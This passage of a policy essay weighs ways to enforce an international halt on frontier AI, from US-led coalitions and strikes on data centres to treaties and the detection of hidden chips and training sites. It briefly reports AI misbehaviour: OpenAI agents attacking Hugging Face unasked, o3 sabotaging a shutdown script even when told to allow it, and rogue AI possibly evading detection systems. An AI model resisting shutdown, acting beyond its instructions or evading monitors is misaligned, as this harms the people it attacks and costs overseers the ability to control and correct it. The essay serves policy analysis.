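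He dismissed a treaty between equals because he thought that if a few months' advantage could be decisive, each side would be too tempted to break the agreement. He wanted the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once its rivals could see that they had lost, it would promise to leave their governments alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on building their own. The notes in *AGI as National Security* trace the proposed regime to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, and the coalition to the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

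Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead because he thought that controlling superhuman AI was an unsolved but solvable problem, and that the leader would need time to solve it during a very fast race. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but one or two months wouldn't.

He used the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army with few losses, to show what a technological lead can do. The war is a good example of winning a battle but a more mixed example of winning the right to inspect. Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors and obstructed them for years. It had given up most of its forbidden weapons, so the pressure had worked better than the victors knew, and their uncertainty helped cause the 2003 war.

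*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts against events, found them more convincing on computing and electricity than on political coalitions, which a plan for enforcement depends on. The US government loosened its chip controls when he had expected it to tighten security, and research on deceptive AI weakened his optimism about safety.

### Amodei slows down

By January 2026 Amodei was urging democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The Decoder reported that he also wanted them to use AI only in ways that wouldn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A worldwide search for hidden AI projects would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

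In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

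His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly in that order, so talks with China could begin while China was still competing. In 2024 he had expected adversaries to cooperate after falling behind.

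Training and technical progress would continue under Amodei's pacing plan, which he says is not a halt. He still wants the United States to stay ahead of China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Beijing interpreted the essay as a plan to contain China, which is likely to make his third step harder.

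His numbers are hard to fit together. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. But Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that he also accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Estimates from 2025 put that lead at around six months. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in a year and American AI would have been delayed by only six months. Getting the rest of the extra year or two would require slowing China as well.

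That calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless. If the accusation is true, slower American development would give Chinese companies less to copy, and the American lead would last longer.

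President Trump wants the United States to keep its lead in AI without slowing development. He called demands that his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

### When the rival is about to win

A policy of stopping only rivals needs to say what happens if a rival is about to reach AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes up this question. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked in the Obama White House. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether that is true, and works out the consequences by what he calls "informed speculation".

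He divides the future into four phases:

1. The United States and China are both pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other doesn't.
4. Both have it.

The second phase is presumably the last good time to intervene, since a state that already had AGI might use it to defend itself. But Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe it. A government might then not know which phase it was in.

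Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. The state would have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, which requires the AI to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He thinks this sometimes wouldn't work at all. If he is right, the victory Aschenbrenner describes is less certain, and the case for risking a war to prevent a Chinese victory is weaker. Stokes isn't sure that China is racing either. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

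He makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, to track the inputs to AGI, to open diplomatic channels with China, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. He does not mention a military strike in his summary or in any of the nine recommendations.

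Stokes discusses strikes in the body of the study, where he considers what a "laggard state" could do about a "leading state". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the main passages. The laggard could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are the "final option", which Stokes calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. According to press reports, he also considers striking before China has AGI and wants agencies to work out the targets, the weapons and the risk of a general war. At an online event, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such action.

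| What Stokes wrote or said | How others put it |
|---|---|
| Hold an exercise on when and how to intervene | Begin "readiness drills", up to and including strikes (Wilkins) |
| Bombing is the last and most dangerous option | "Bomb Chinese data centers" (TechRadar) |
| Assess what intelligence would justify action | "Proposes Military Strikes" (OECD) |
| Suppose AGI, without judging whether it will come | AGI is inevitable (Wilkins, TechRadar) |

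The right-hand column draws on Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, on TechRadar, and on OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents. Chinese state media were harsher. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and accused Stokes of floating a preemptive strike. An attack on a country that isn't about to attack anyone would be preventive rather than preemptive, and so harder to justify.

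The headlines present a contingency as a proposal, but they didn't invent the contingency. Stokes plainly wants the government to prepare for intervention, and a government that rehearses when to intervene is treating it as a real possibility. His labels could apply to either country. If the United States is the leading state, the same passage describes what China might do to an American project, which is the situation Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM. Stokes isn't simply a hawk, since he and his colleague Daniel Remler have urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI, as CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) notes.

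Even a successful attack might only delay the target's AI development. A model described in *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates that destroying a country's AI chips on a large scale would delay it by roughly one to five years, and by less if its government took over the surviving chips.

### What a lead buys

The best reason to stay ahead is that a lead pays for enforcement and makes trust less necessary.

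A coalition that builds the best AI has money and something to trade. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead, and reports that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of US output. A country that wants to use those clusters has a reason to accept the owners' terms. A power that had given up frontier AI would have to pay its inspectors out of taxes and would have less to offer other countries. It might also fall behind in the tools it needs to find covert projects as those projects get smaller.

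Suppose China secretly breaks a halt that the United States is observing. The hidden project takes the lead as soon as it passes the agreed limit. If the United States instead keeps a one-year lead, the project has to make up that year first, which gives American intelligence time to find it. The coalition can therefore tolerate imperfect detection and doesn't have to trust Beijing.

A coalition can also begin without anyone's permission. The United States already limits China's access to chips, so this is the only view described so far that a government has partly put into practice, though inconsistently. In 2026 Trump's administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and two CNAS analysts warned that the sales threatened one of America's main advantages.

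### Nobody stops at the front

This policy halts everyone except the people most likely to build the dangerous system first. If the danger is that AI escapes its makers' control, it should appear first in the most advanced systems, which the coalition intends to keep building. Tegmark makes essentially this objection to the entente. He thinks that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built, and an American victory would damage American security.

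The events that changed Amodei's mind support Tegmark's argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may disclose more than Chinese ones, but chip controls on China would not have prevented any of the American incidents.

The coalition responds to the enforcement dilemma by accepting that it will build AI above the danger level and betting that it can align the AI in time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in this position, since Amodei warns that AI may escape human control yet wants the United States to lead in it, as though whoever leads will still be in charge. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because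 Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

The contradiction is less severe if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei both intend. But the coalition also needs that lead to maintain the military superiority that is meant to make rivals accept its terms. Each month it spends on making its AI safe lets rivals catch up by a month, which shrinks that superiority. A lead of several years might be long enough for both. With six months, the coalition would probably have to choose between them, even if its leaders were willing to slow down.

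Aschenbrenner and Amodei also have a financial stake in continued AI progress. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, and critics accuse Anthropic, which Amodei heads, of stoking fear to limit competition. Their arguments should be judged on their merits, but a plan that lets the leading companies continue while their competitors stop deserves extra scrutiny when the head of a leading company proposes it.

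Amodei's embedded evaluators are the closest this view comes to enforcement against the leading developers. They would see inside the companies and could report what they found. He wants governments to require every frontier company to admit them, but nothing in his plan would make the leading government stop.

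## The case against imposing a halt by force

Every plan so far requires someone to have the power to make others stop. Some critics say merely intending to use such power makes the world more dangerous, and others say whoever held it would abuse it. Some strategists think a country could survive a rival's lead in AI and needn't prevent it. Opponents of arms control object to the halt itself because they expect only one side to keep its promises.

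### The fear of a group that plans to act

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that a group's decision to impose its will can do harm before the group has acted. Suppose an AI lab plans to build AGI and use it to burn everyone else's GPUs. He expects other labs to fear that it is about to destroy the world by mistake, and to become desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The plan therefore speeds up the race it was supposed to end. He thinks these side effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from ever happening.

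Fear of what a leading AI lab might do has already helped motivate a competitor. In 2015 Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that, since AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first, and they went on to found OpenAI. Two years later, two of their co-founders wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". DeepMind had not announced any plan to impose its will on others, and a lab that did so would presumably frighten its competitors more.

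Critch's lab would also have to hire people willing to violate property law and national borders. He imagines its chief executive wondering whether one of them will secretly leave with a thumb drive and turn the AGI against the company to serve a different idea of the greater good. The hiring would probably also harm the lab's judgement, because people chosen for their readiness to override others would be a poor check on a leader who mistook a harmless competitor for a dangerous one.

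Critch wrote about companies, and only part of his argument applies to governments. A government can recruit soldiers and spies without worrying much that they will steal its weapons. But its rivals have more to fear from it than from any company, so his point about fear applies strongly to a single state that intends to halt everyone else. It applies less to a treaty, because countries that help write the rules have less reason to fear them, and a frightened outsider can usually join. An outsider that refuses would still face a coalition that claims the right to bomb its data centres.

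### Pivotal processes

Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he doesn't want any one person, institution or AI system to bring it about. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many actors each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a worldwide network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various states installed them on their own territory.

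He thinks a process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would alarm others by planning to transform the world alone. He doesn't predict success, and says many hard coordination problems stand in the way.

Yudkowsky thought Critch's proposal hid the same coercion behind vaguer words. He asked who would run the resulting dictatorship, and whether AI-guided drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan in order to spare civilians. He cited George Orwell's essay on how vague political language makes terrible things sound acceptable. He said nobody could judge whether the proposal was less frightening than burning GPUs until Critch made it more specific.

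Other readers tried to make the proposal specific and found problems. One took the pulse devices to be warheads and asked what an American system would do if it detected rogue AI in China or Russia. It might have to fire a missile into a nuclear-armed country, perhaps because of a false alarm. Another pointed out that software complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complex enough to hack, so a capable AI might prevent it from raising an alarm until it was too late to act.

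Yudkowsky is right that a process needs force as soon as one important country refuses to take part, and Critch's essay doesn't explain what would happen then. But it matters who holds that force. If each government controlled only the devices on its own soil, no one could switch off the whole world's computers, and most of the coercion would be ordinary law enforcement. Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness also applies to his own position, since he has never described the pivotal act he would prefer.

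The two men also differ about how likely disaster is. A participant who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism pointed out that a lab that refuses to attempt a drastic act is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but somebody else may cause one later. If extinction is nearly certain without a drastic act, Critch's caution won't prevent it. If the risk is a few percent, a drastic act could easily do more harm than it prevents by frightening every other lab and government.

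By Critch's reasoning, MIRI's treaty is better than a single enforcer, because many governments would be responsible for tracking their own chips and policing their own companies. The treaty is still more centralised than the process he describes, since two countries would control the council.

### Who controls the enforcer

Turchin lists several dangers in his own plan for one state to police the world with narrow AI. That state could become a global totalitarian government, which Bostrom described in 2002 as an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently ruin humanity's future. Turchin thinks such a government might fall into unlimited corruption and eventually fail catastrophically, and that people who resisted it might resort to catastrophic terrorism. If the government didn't build more advanced AI, it might fail to foresee new dangers, but if it did, it would have to solve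 the problem of controlling that AI.

His plan assumes a rational and cautious superpower, but he admits that real governments may be nothing like that. He describes a "mafia state", whose officials take risks with public power, keep the benefits and leave the harm to everyone else. Because these officials care mostly about survival and quick gains, they make poor strategic decisions. Smaller abuses are well documented even in countries with working courts. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported a dozen cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance, several times to spy on romantic partners.

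AI could weaken an old check on this kind of abuse. Police states have needed huge numbers of people, who could refuse orders, leak secrets or do the work badly. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, plus many informants. At that ratio, watching the world's 8 billion people would take about 45 million officers. If software did most of the watching, a small group could run the system with the cooperation of far fewer people. Some recent writing on AI and the concentration of power warns that automated armies and bureaucracies could make authoritarian rule more durable than ever before. That is conjecture, because no government has automated its army or police to that degree.

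The system might also outlast its purpose. A halt is meant to end when people can build advanced AI safely, but if the enforcing power decides when that is, it would have to give up its own supremacy to end the halt. Governments are reluctant to surrender much smaller powers. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later.

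Surveillance programmes sometimes end. Congress stopped the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but only after the contractor Edward Snowden had revealed it and an appeals court had ruled against it. A state that policed the whole world would answer to no outside court, and its surveillance would make leakers easier to catch.

The danger of capture is greatest when a single state enforces the halt. MIRI's proposed treaty divides the power between the United States and China, which would make it hard for either to turn the council against the other. But together they would control the supply of AI chips, and they could agree to use that control against everyone else.

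Dividing power between governments also does little to protect people from their own government. A government could use the treaty's methods for policing AI researchers against its critics and claim that the treaty required it. The main protection is the treaty's narrow scope. It involves far less surveillance than Bostrom's panopticon, but it would have to widen if forbidden projects became smaller.

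### Riding out a rival's lead

A government might want to impose a halt because it fears that a rival with better AI could defeat it. Frelinger and Mueller, the RAND researchers who proposed the AGI Rideout strategy, want the United States to be able to survive a rival's lead, rather than to win the race or slow it. They want it to protect its AI industry from attack and quickly develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce.

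The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. A country could "ride out" an attack if its forces could survive without responding at once. In the 1950s each superpower feared that the other might disarm it by surprise. By the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive a first strike, so their leaders had more options and crises became less intense. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Frelinger explains that this made the system more forgiving of mistakes, because leaders no longer had to make a life-or-death decision immediately. He wants to gain time in the same way during the transition to AGI.

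Suppose China used AI to build a much better cyberweapon. If the United States had backups, well-defended networks and a team ready to produce a countermeasure, the weapon would do less damage and China would gain less by using it. The United States would then have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres before the weapon was ready. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review on a blog, the strategy also includes dispersing and duplicating infrastructure, protecting important staff, and creating two agencies, a National Intelligence Center for AI and a Strategic AI Response Agency.

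Rideout assumes that a lead in AI turns into military power slowly enough for others to adapt. Frelinger expects a long transition, with AI advancing faster in some fields than in others. The reviewer objects that AI, unlike nuclear warheads, might improve itself. If it improved fast enough, resilience would only postpone defeat. Nobody knows how fast AI could improve itself, but Amodei's report that it has been speeding up its own development makes the assumption harder to rely on than it was when the strategy appeared in April.

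The strategy also requires the United States to notice new threats in time. The reviewer sees a contradiction because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they rely on intelligence about its military uses. But new missiles and drones need factories and tests that satellites can see, even if the AI that designed them went undetected. The objection is much stronger for cyberweapons, which need neither.

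Another assumption, that the main danger is conflict between states, matters more for a halt. Mueller says that he and Frelinger are mainly concerned with such conflict, though he acknowledges that AI raises other concerns. If the danger is that an AI escapes its makers' control, it makes little difference whether other countries can survive a Chinese lead. Duplicated, well-protected data centres might even make such an AI harder to shut down. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes a broader kind of resilience. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and applies the idea to the economy and communities as well as to national security. That could help with job losses or cyberattacks, but recovery from human extinction is impossible.

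Rideout is thus a good answer to a state that wants to stop its rivals because it fears being dominated, but a poor one to a treaty meant to prevent loss of control. Mueller has one argument that would apply to both. He compares the competition to shooting rapids because he thinks technology has its own momentum and governments have little influence over its speed. If so, no one could enforce a halt. But governments haven't seriously tried to slow AI, and only a few companies make the chips it needs, so his confidence seems premature.

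The two plans would also conflict. MIRI would gather chips into a few declared sites, where inspectors could watch them, while Rideout would spread them out so that an enemy couldn't destroy them. Frelinger and Mueller want to keep as many options open as possible, but dispersing the chips could rule out a later halt. In the RAND video *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) argues more generally that a moratorium and six other basic strategies all rest on unresolved assumptions, and that committing to any of them too early or too late removes choices.

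### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to signing an agreement with China but not to coercing it. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind in the best AI models and the hardware that runs them, so it could catch up by secretly speeding up while the treaty slowed everyone else down.

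Opponents of a forced halt also argue that inspectors couldn't verify compliance. One model can do legal work, write scam emails and help with protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They cite German rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on nuclear agreements as historical examples.

The argument about verification is strongest against a treaty that limits how people use AI. MIRI's treaty mainly limits training and requires large groups of chips to be at declared sites, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what each model was for, though they would still have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan needs similar monitoring. They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud computing, software and expertise. That includes chips already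 in circulation, which the United States would have to track. They cite smuggling cases and Chinese attempts to rent restricted chips through the cloud to show that people can evade current controls. If better policing could fix those controls, it could also help enforce a treaty.

The historical record is more mixed than they suggest. By their own account, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Versailles treaty but lacked the will to respond, so the failure was political. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors checked the other. But the 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Arms control worked better for large objects that inspectors could count than for work hidden in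 laboratories, and AI currently depends on large objects, though that may change.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote their section on the state of AI, which contains most of their argument about verification. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the paper's conclusion seems inconsistent with some of the evidence. The section reports that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. The section also suggests that limiting the spread of such systems is extremely important, yet the paper concludes that the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible.

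Their objection applies to a treaty but hardly at all to a single state enforcing a halt, because that state wouldn't need China's promise. It is most serious where MIRI's treaty depends on consent, since China could veto inspections on its own territory. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre raises a related worry that a moratorium might stop a rogue AI but let China or another country race ahead. That is a serious problem for a moratorium that binds only one side, but the purpose of enforcement is to prevent it.

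Whether rivals who distrust each other could keep an agreement depends partly on their incentives. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a mathematical model of two such states. Each first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, each chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state tempted to cheat so it can reach AGI first will be deterred only if it expects the other side to detect and punish it. A government that can't see inside its own AI industry can't prove that it is complying.

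In the model, restraint doesn't require friendship, but both governments must make their industries visible. If Beijing refused, Dodge and Hochberg would be right to reject the deal. They treat cheating as part of the regime's character, whereas in the model it is a choice that depends on the chance of being caught. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) is more hopeful, and points to the 2024 agreement that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That agreement is weak evidence, because it required little of either side and has no inspectors. Waiting for trust to develop also weakens deterrence in the model, because less time remains to punish a cheat as AGI gets closer. Detection then deters less, and only penalties that would still matter after AGI arrived could make up for that.

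## Whether secret AI development can be found

A state's chances of cheating on a halt without being caught depend mostly on the size of its project. Researchers have tested how well outsiders can recognise very large data centres. They know much less about detecting small ones, and hardly anything about detecting research that needs only a few chips.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public directory of data centres, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site that nobody is hiding. Epoch estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips, uses 237 megawatts for its computers and cost $9 billion. It expects the computing power to more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028. Its analysts work from satellite pictures, regulatory filings, and a model that estimates a building's electricity use from its cooling equipment. They are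 less sure who uses the chips, and mark their answer, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

The sites Epoch has located hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, but a wider search would find more. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch explains that some data centres are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. An intelligence agency with informants and intercepted messages should do better, though it is hard to tell from public information how much better.

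### Where the search breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power below which a method of control stops working.

They find no such point for declared sites. Inspectors monitor chips individually, so a stricter limit gives them more chips to watch but makes no single chip harder to watch. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also finds that states could probably verify rules on AI in declared data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre, trusted by both sides, for checking sensitive records.

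Koopmanschap and Barten are nearly as confident about new chips, because so few factories make them. In the worst case, governments could stop production. If weaker chips eventually became good enough for a forbidden project, somebody might build a secret factory to make them, but it would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Hidden sites are the weak point in detection because smaller sites leave less evidence. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which is unusual for a building whose computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3% of American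 commercial buildings, or some 180,000, have central chillers. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The best test of this reasoning is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses don't establish where the limit lies, particularly since none came close to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might find smaller sites. The test also provides little evidence about sites whose owners want to hide them.

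Other methods can help, but most need some cooperation from the country under suspicion. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Electricity records can show which customers have a large, steady load, but only if the electricity company or its government will share them. Even then, a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise can reveal underground activity, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding a new one.

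Against a hostile state, an enforcing power would therefore depend mainly on satellites, hackers and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. The sites most likely to escape notice are small ones that look like ordinary commercial buildings, in countries that don't admit inspectors.

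Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think a secret AI cluster is more likely to be hidden on land, either underground or disguised as industry, than on the seabed. Their paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studies a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100s. Their main objection is that large clusters need constant repairs, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Building the cluster would also attract attention, because few shipyards make such capsules and only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables.

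Intelligence agencies can detect underground sites, at least during construction. American intelligence was already watching Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, when President Obama revealed it in 2009, before it had begun operating. But a few successes are weak evidence of the chance of finding any given site, because nobody can count the sites that every agency missed.

### The chips nobody can account for

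If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, they would have to find the hidden stock of older chips only once, when the halt began. That stock would also shrink as chips wore out, because its owner couldn't replace them.

Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the chips that Epoch hasn't matched to an owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is high, since that many chips would fill a hundred sites of the size that satellites can reliably spot.

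American export controls offer some evidence of how chips go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Court cases and investigative reporters had uncovered evidence of nearly 300,000. If the median is right, the public record accounts for less than half of the smuggled chips, and investigators traced some of those only after they had gone.

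A halt could be easier to enforce than the American chip controls in some ways and harder in others. The Chinese buyers didn't have to hide the chips from their own government, whereas a treaty that China enforced would put that government on the inspectors' side. But the American controls had a simpler aim than a worldwide register of chips, and the United States could use its own laws and customs officers and had jurisdiction over the chips' main designer.

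The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group thinks the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in very large data centres, and Nvidia's and TSMC's records would show where the rest went. An interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99% of the relevant computing power in large data centres that governments could declare.

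This estimate conflicts less with Epoch's numbers than it appears to, because Epoch had only public information, while Plan A assumes that both governments can inspect the companies' records. But the estimate is a forecast of what those inspections would find, and no government has tried them. Even if governments found 98.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain hidden.

The number of chips a search misses also grows with the total number of chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader cited a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, and someone replied that the estimate doesn't allow for the chance that somebody finds the project. A project that size would be 1.5% of a stock of 100 million. Waiting several years to start a search could therefore leave more chips hidden, even if the search found the same share of them.

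Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because it lets declared projects keep improving under supervision. Rodriguez and Cox report the authors' view that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. A halt offers less of this protection because a small covert project could progress slowly without falling behind.

### Many small sites instead of one

A project that can't hide one large site might try to spread its training across many small ones. Training normally requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, which is why companies put them in the same building. But Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes Google DeepMind research that made training across distant data centres use network capacity about 100 times more efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, and conclude that inspectors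 may have to monitor small data centres.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a promising way to keep chips at known sites out of a distributed training run. Inspectors could limit how much data flows in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still serve customers, because answering a user's question takes very little data, but they couldn't share training results with other groups, which takes a great deal. This wouldn't help with chips the inspectors haven't found.

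MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that staff would expose a secret training network, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of installations. MIRI doubts that any government could guarantee that no technician would report the network, or that it could hide every site from foreign intelligence agencies. A network with fewer, larger sites would need fewer technicians, but those sites would be easier to see.

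Secrets do leak from large projects, but sometimes slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which employed over 100,000 people. But Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature. Enforcers of an AI halt might need to discover a violation sooner than that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates the effectiveness of whistleblowers as unclear because it depends on how many people a violator employs and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, however, unlike most of the technical methods the paper proposes.

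### How fast the target shrinks

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. Nobody knows the true number, but this one is large enough for satellites to have a good chance of spotting the site. If better methods keep cutting the requirement to a third each year, the run will need about 33,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 11,000 after two. About a month later, it will need fewer than 10,000, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

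The requirement could fall faster. In December 2025 a MIRI researcher estimated that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, a trend called catch-up progress. At those rates, the same project would become hard to detect in seven to ten months. The table shows how many years the requirement would take to fall below each size, for a run of fixed length.

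| H100-equivalents needed | Cooling visible from outside | Falling 3× a year | Falling 16× a year | Falling 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large towers or water chillers | 2.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The faster rates probably overstate the problem for a project trying to build something new. Developers catching up can copy a leader's methods and sometimes train on its models' output, but nobody has built a superintelligence for a covert project to copy. The faster rates may still apply to the early part of such a project, which would first have to match the systems that existed when the halt began.

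Even the slower rate would be a problem for a halt meant to last decades. It would also more than make up for chip failures in a hidden stock. If a tenth of the chips failed each year but a training run needed only a third as many as the year before, the owner's capacity to train models would grow quickly. To address this, MIRI's treaty regulates any cluster bigger than 16 H100s, but that is far below the size that anyone can reliably detect from outside. For small clusters, the treaty depends on an initial count of chips and on people revealing what they know.

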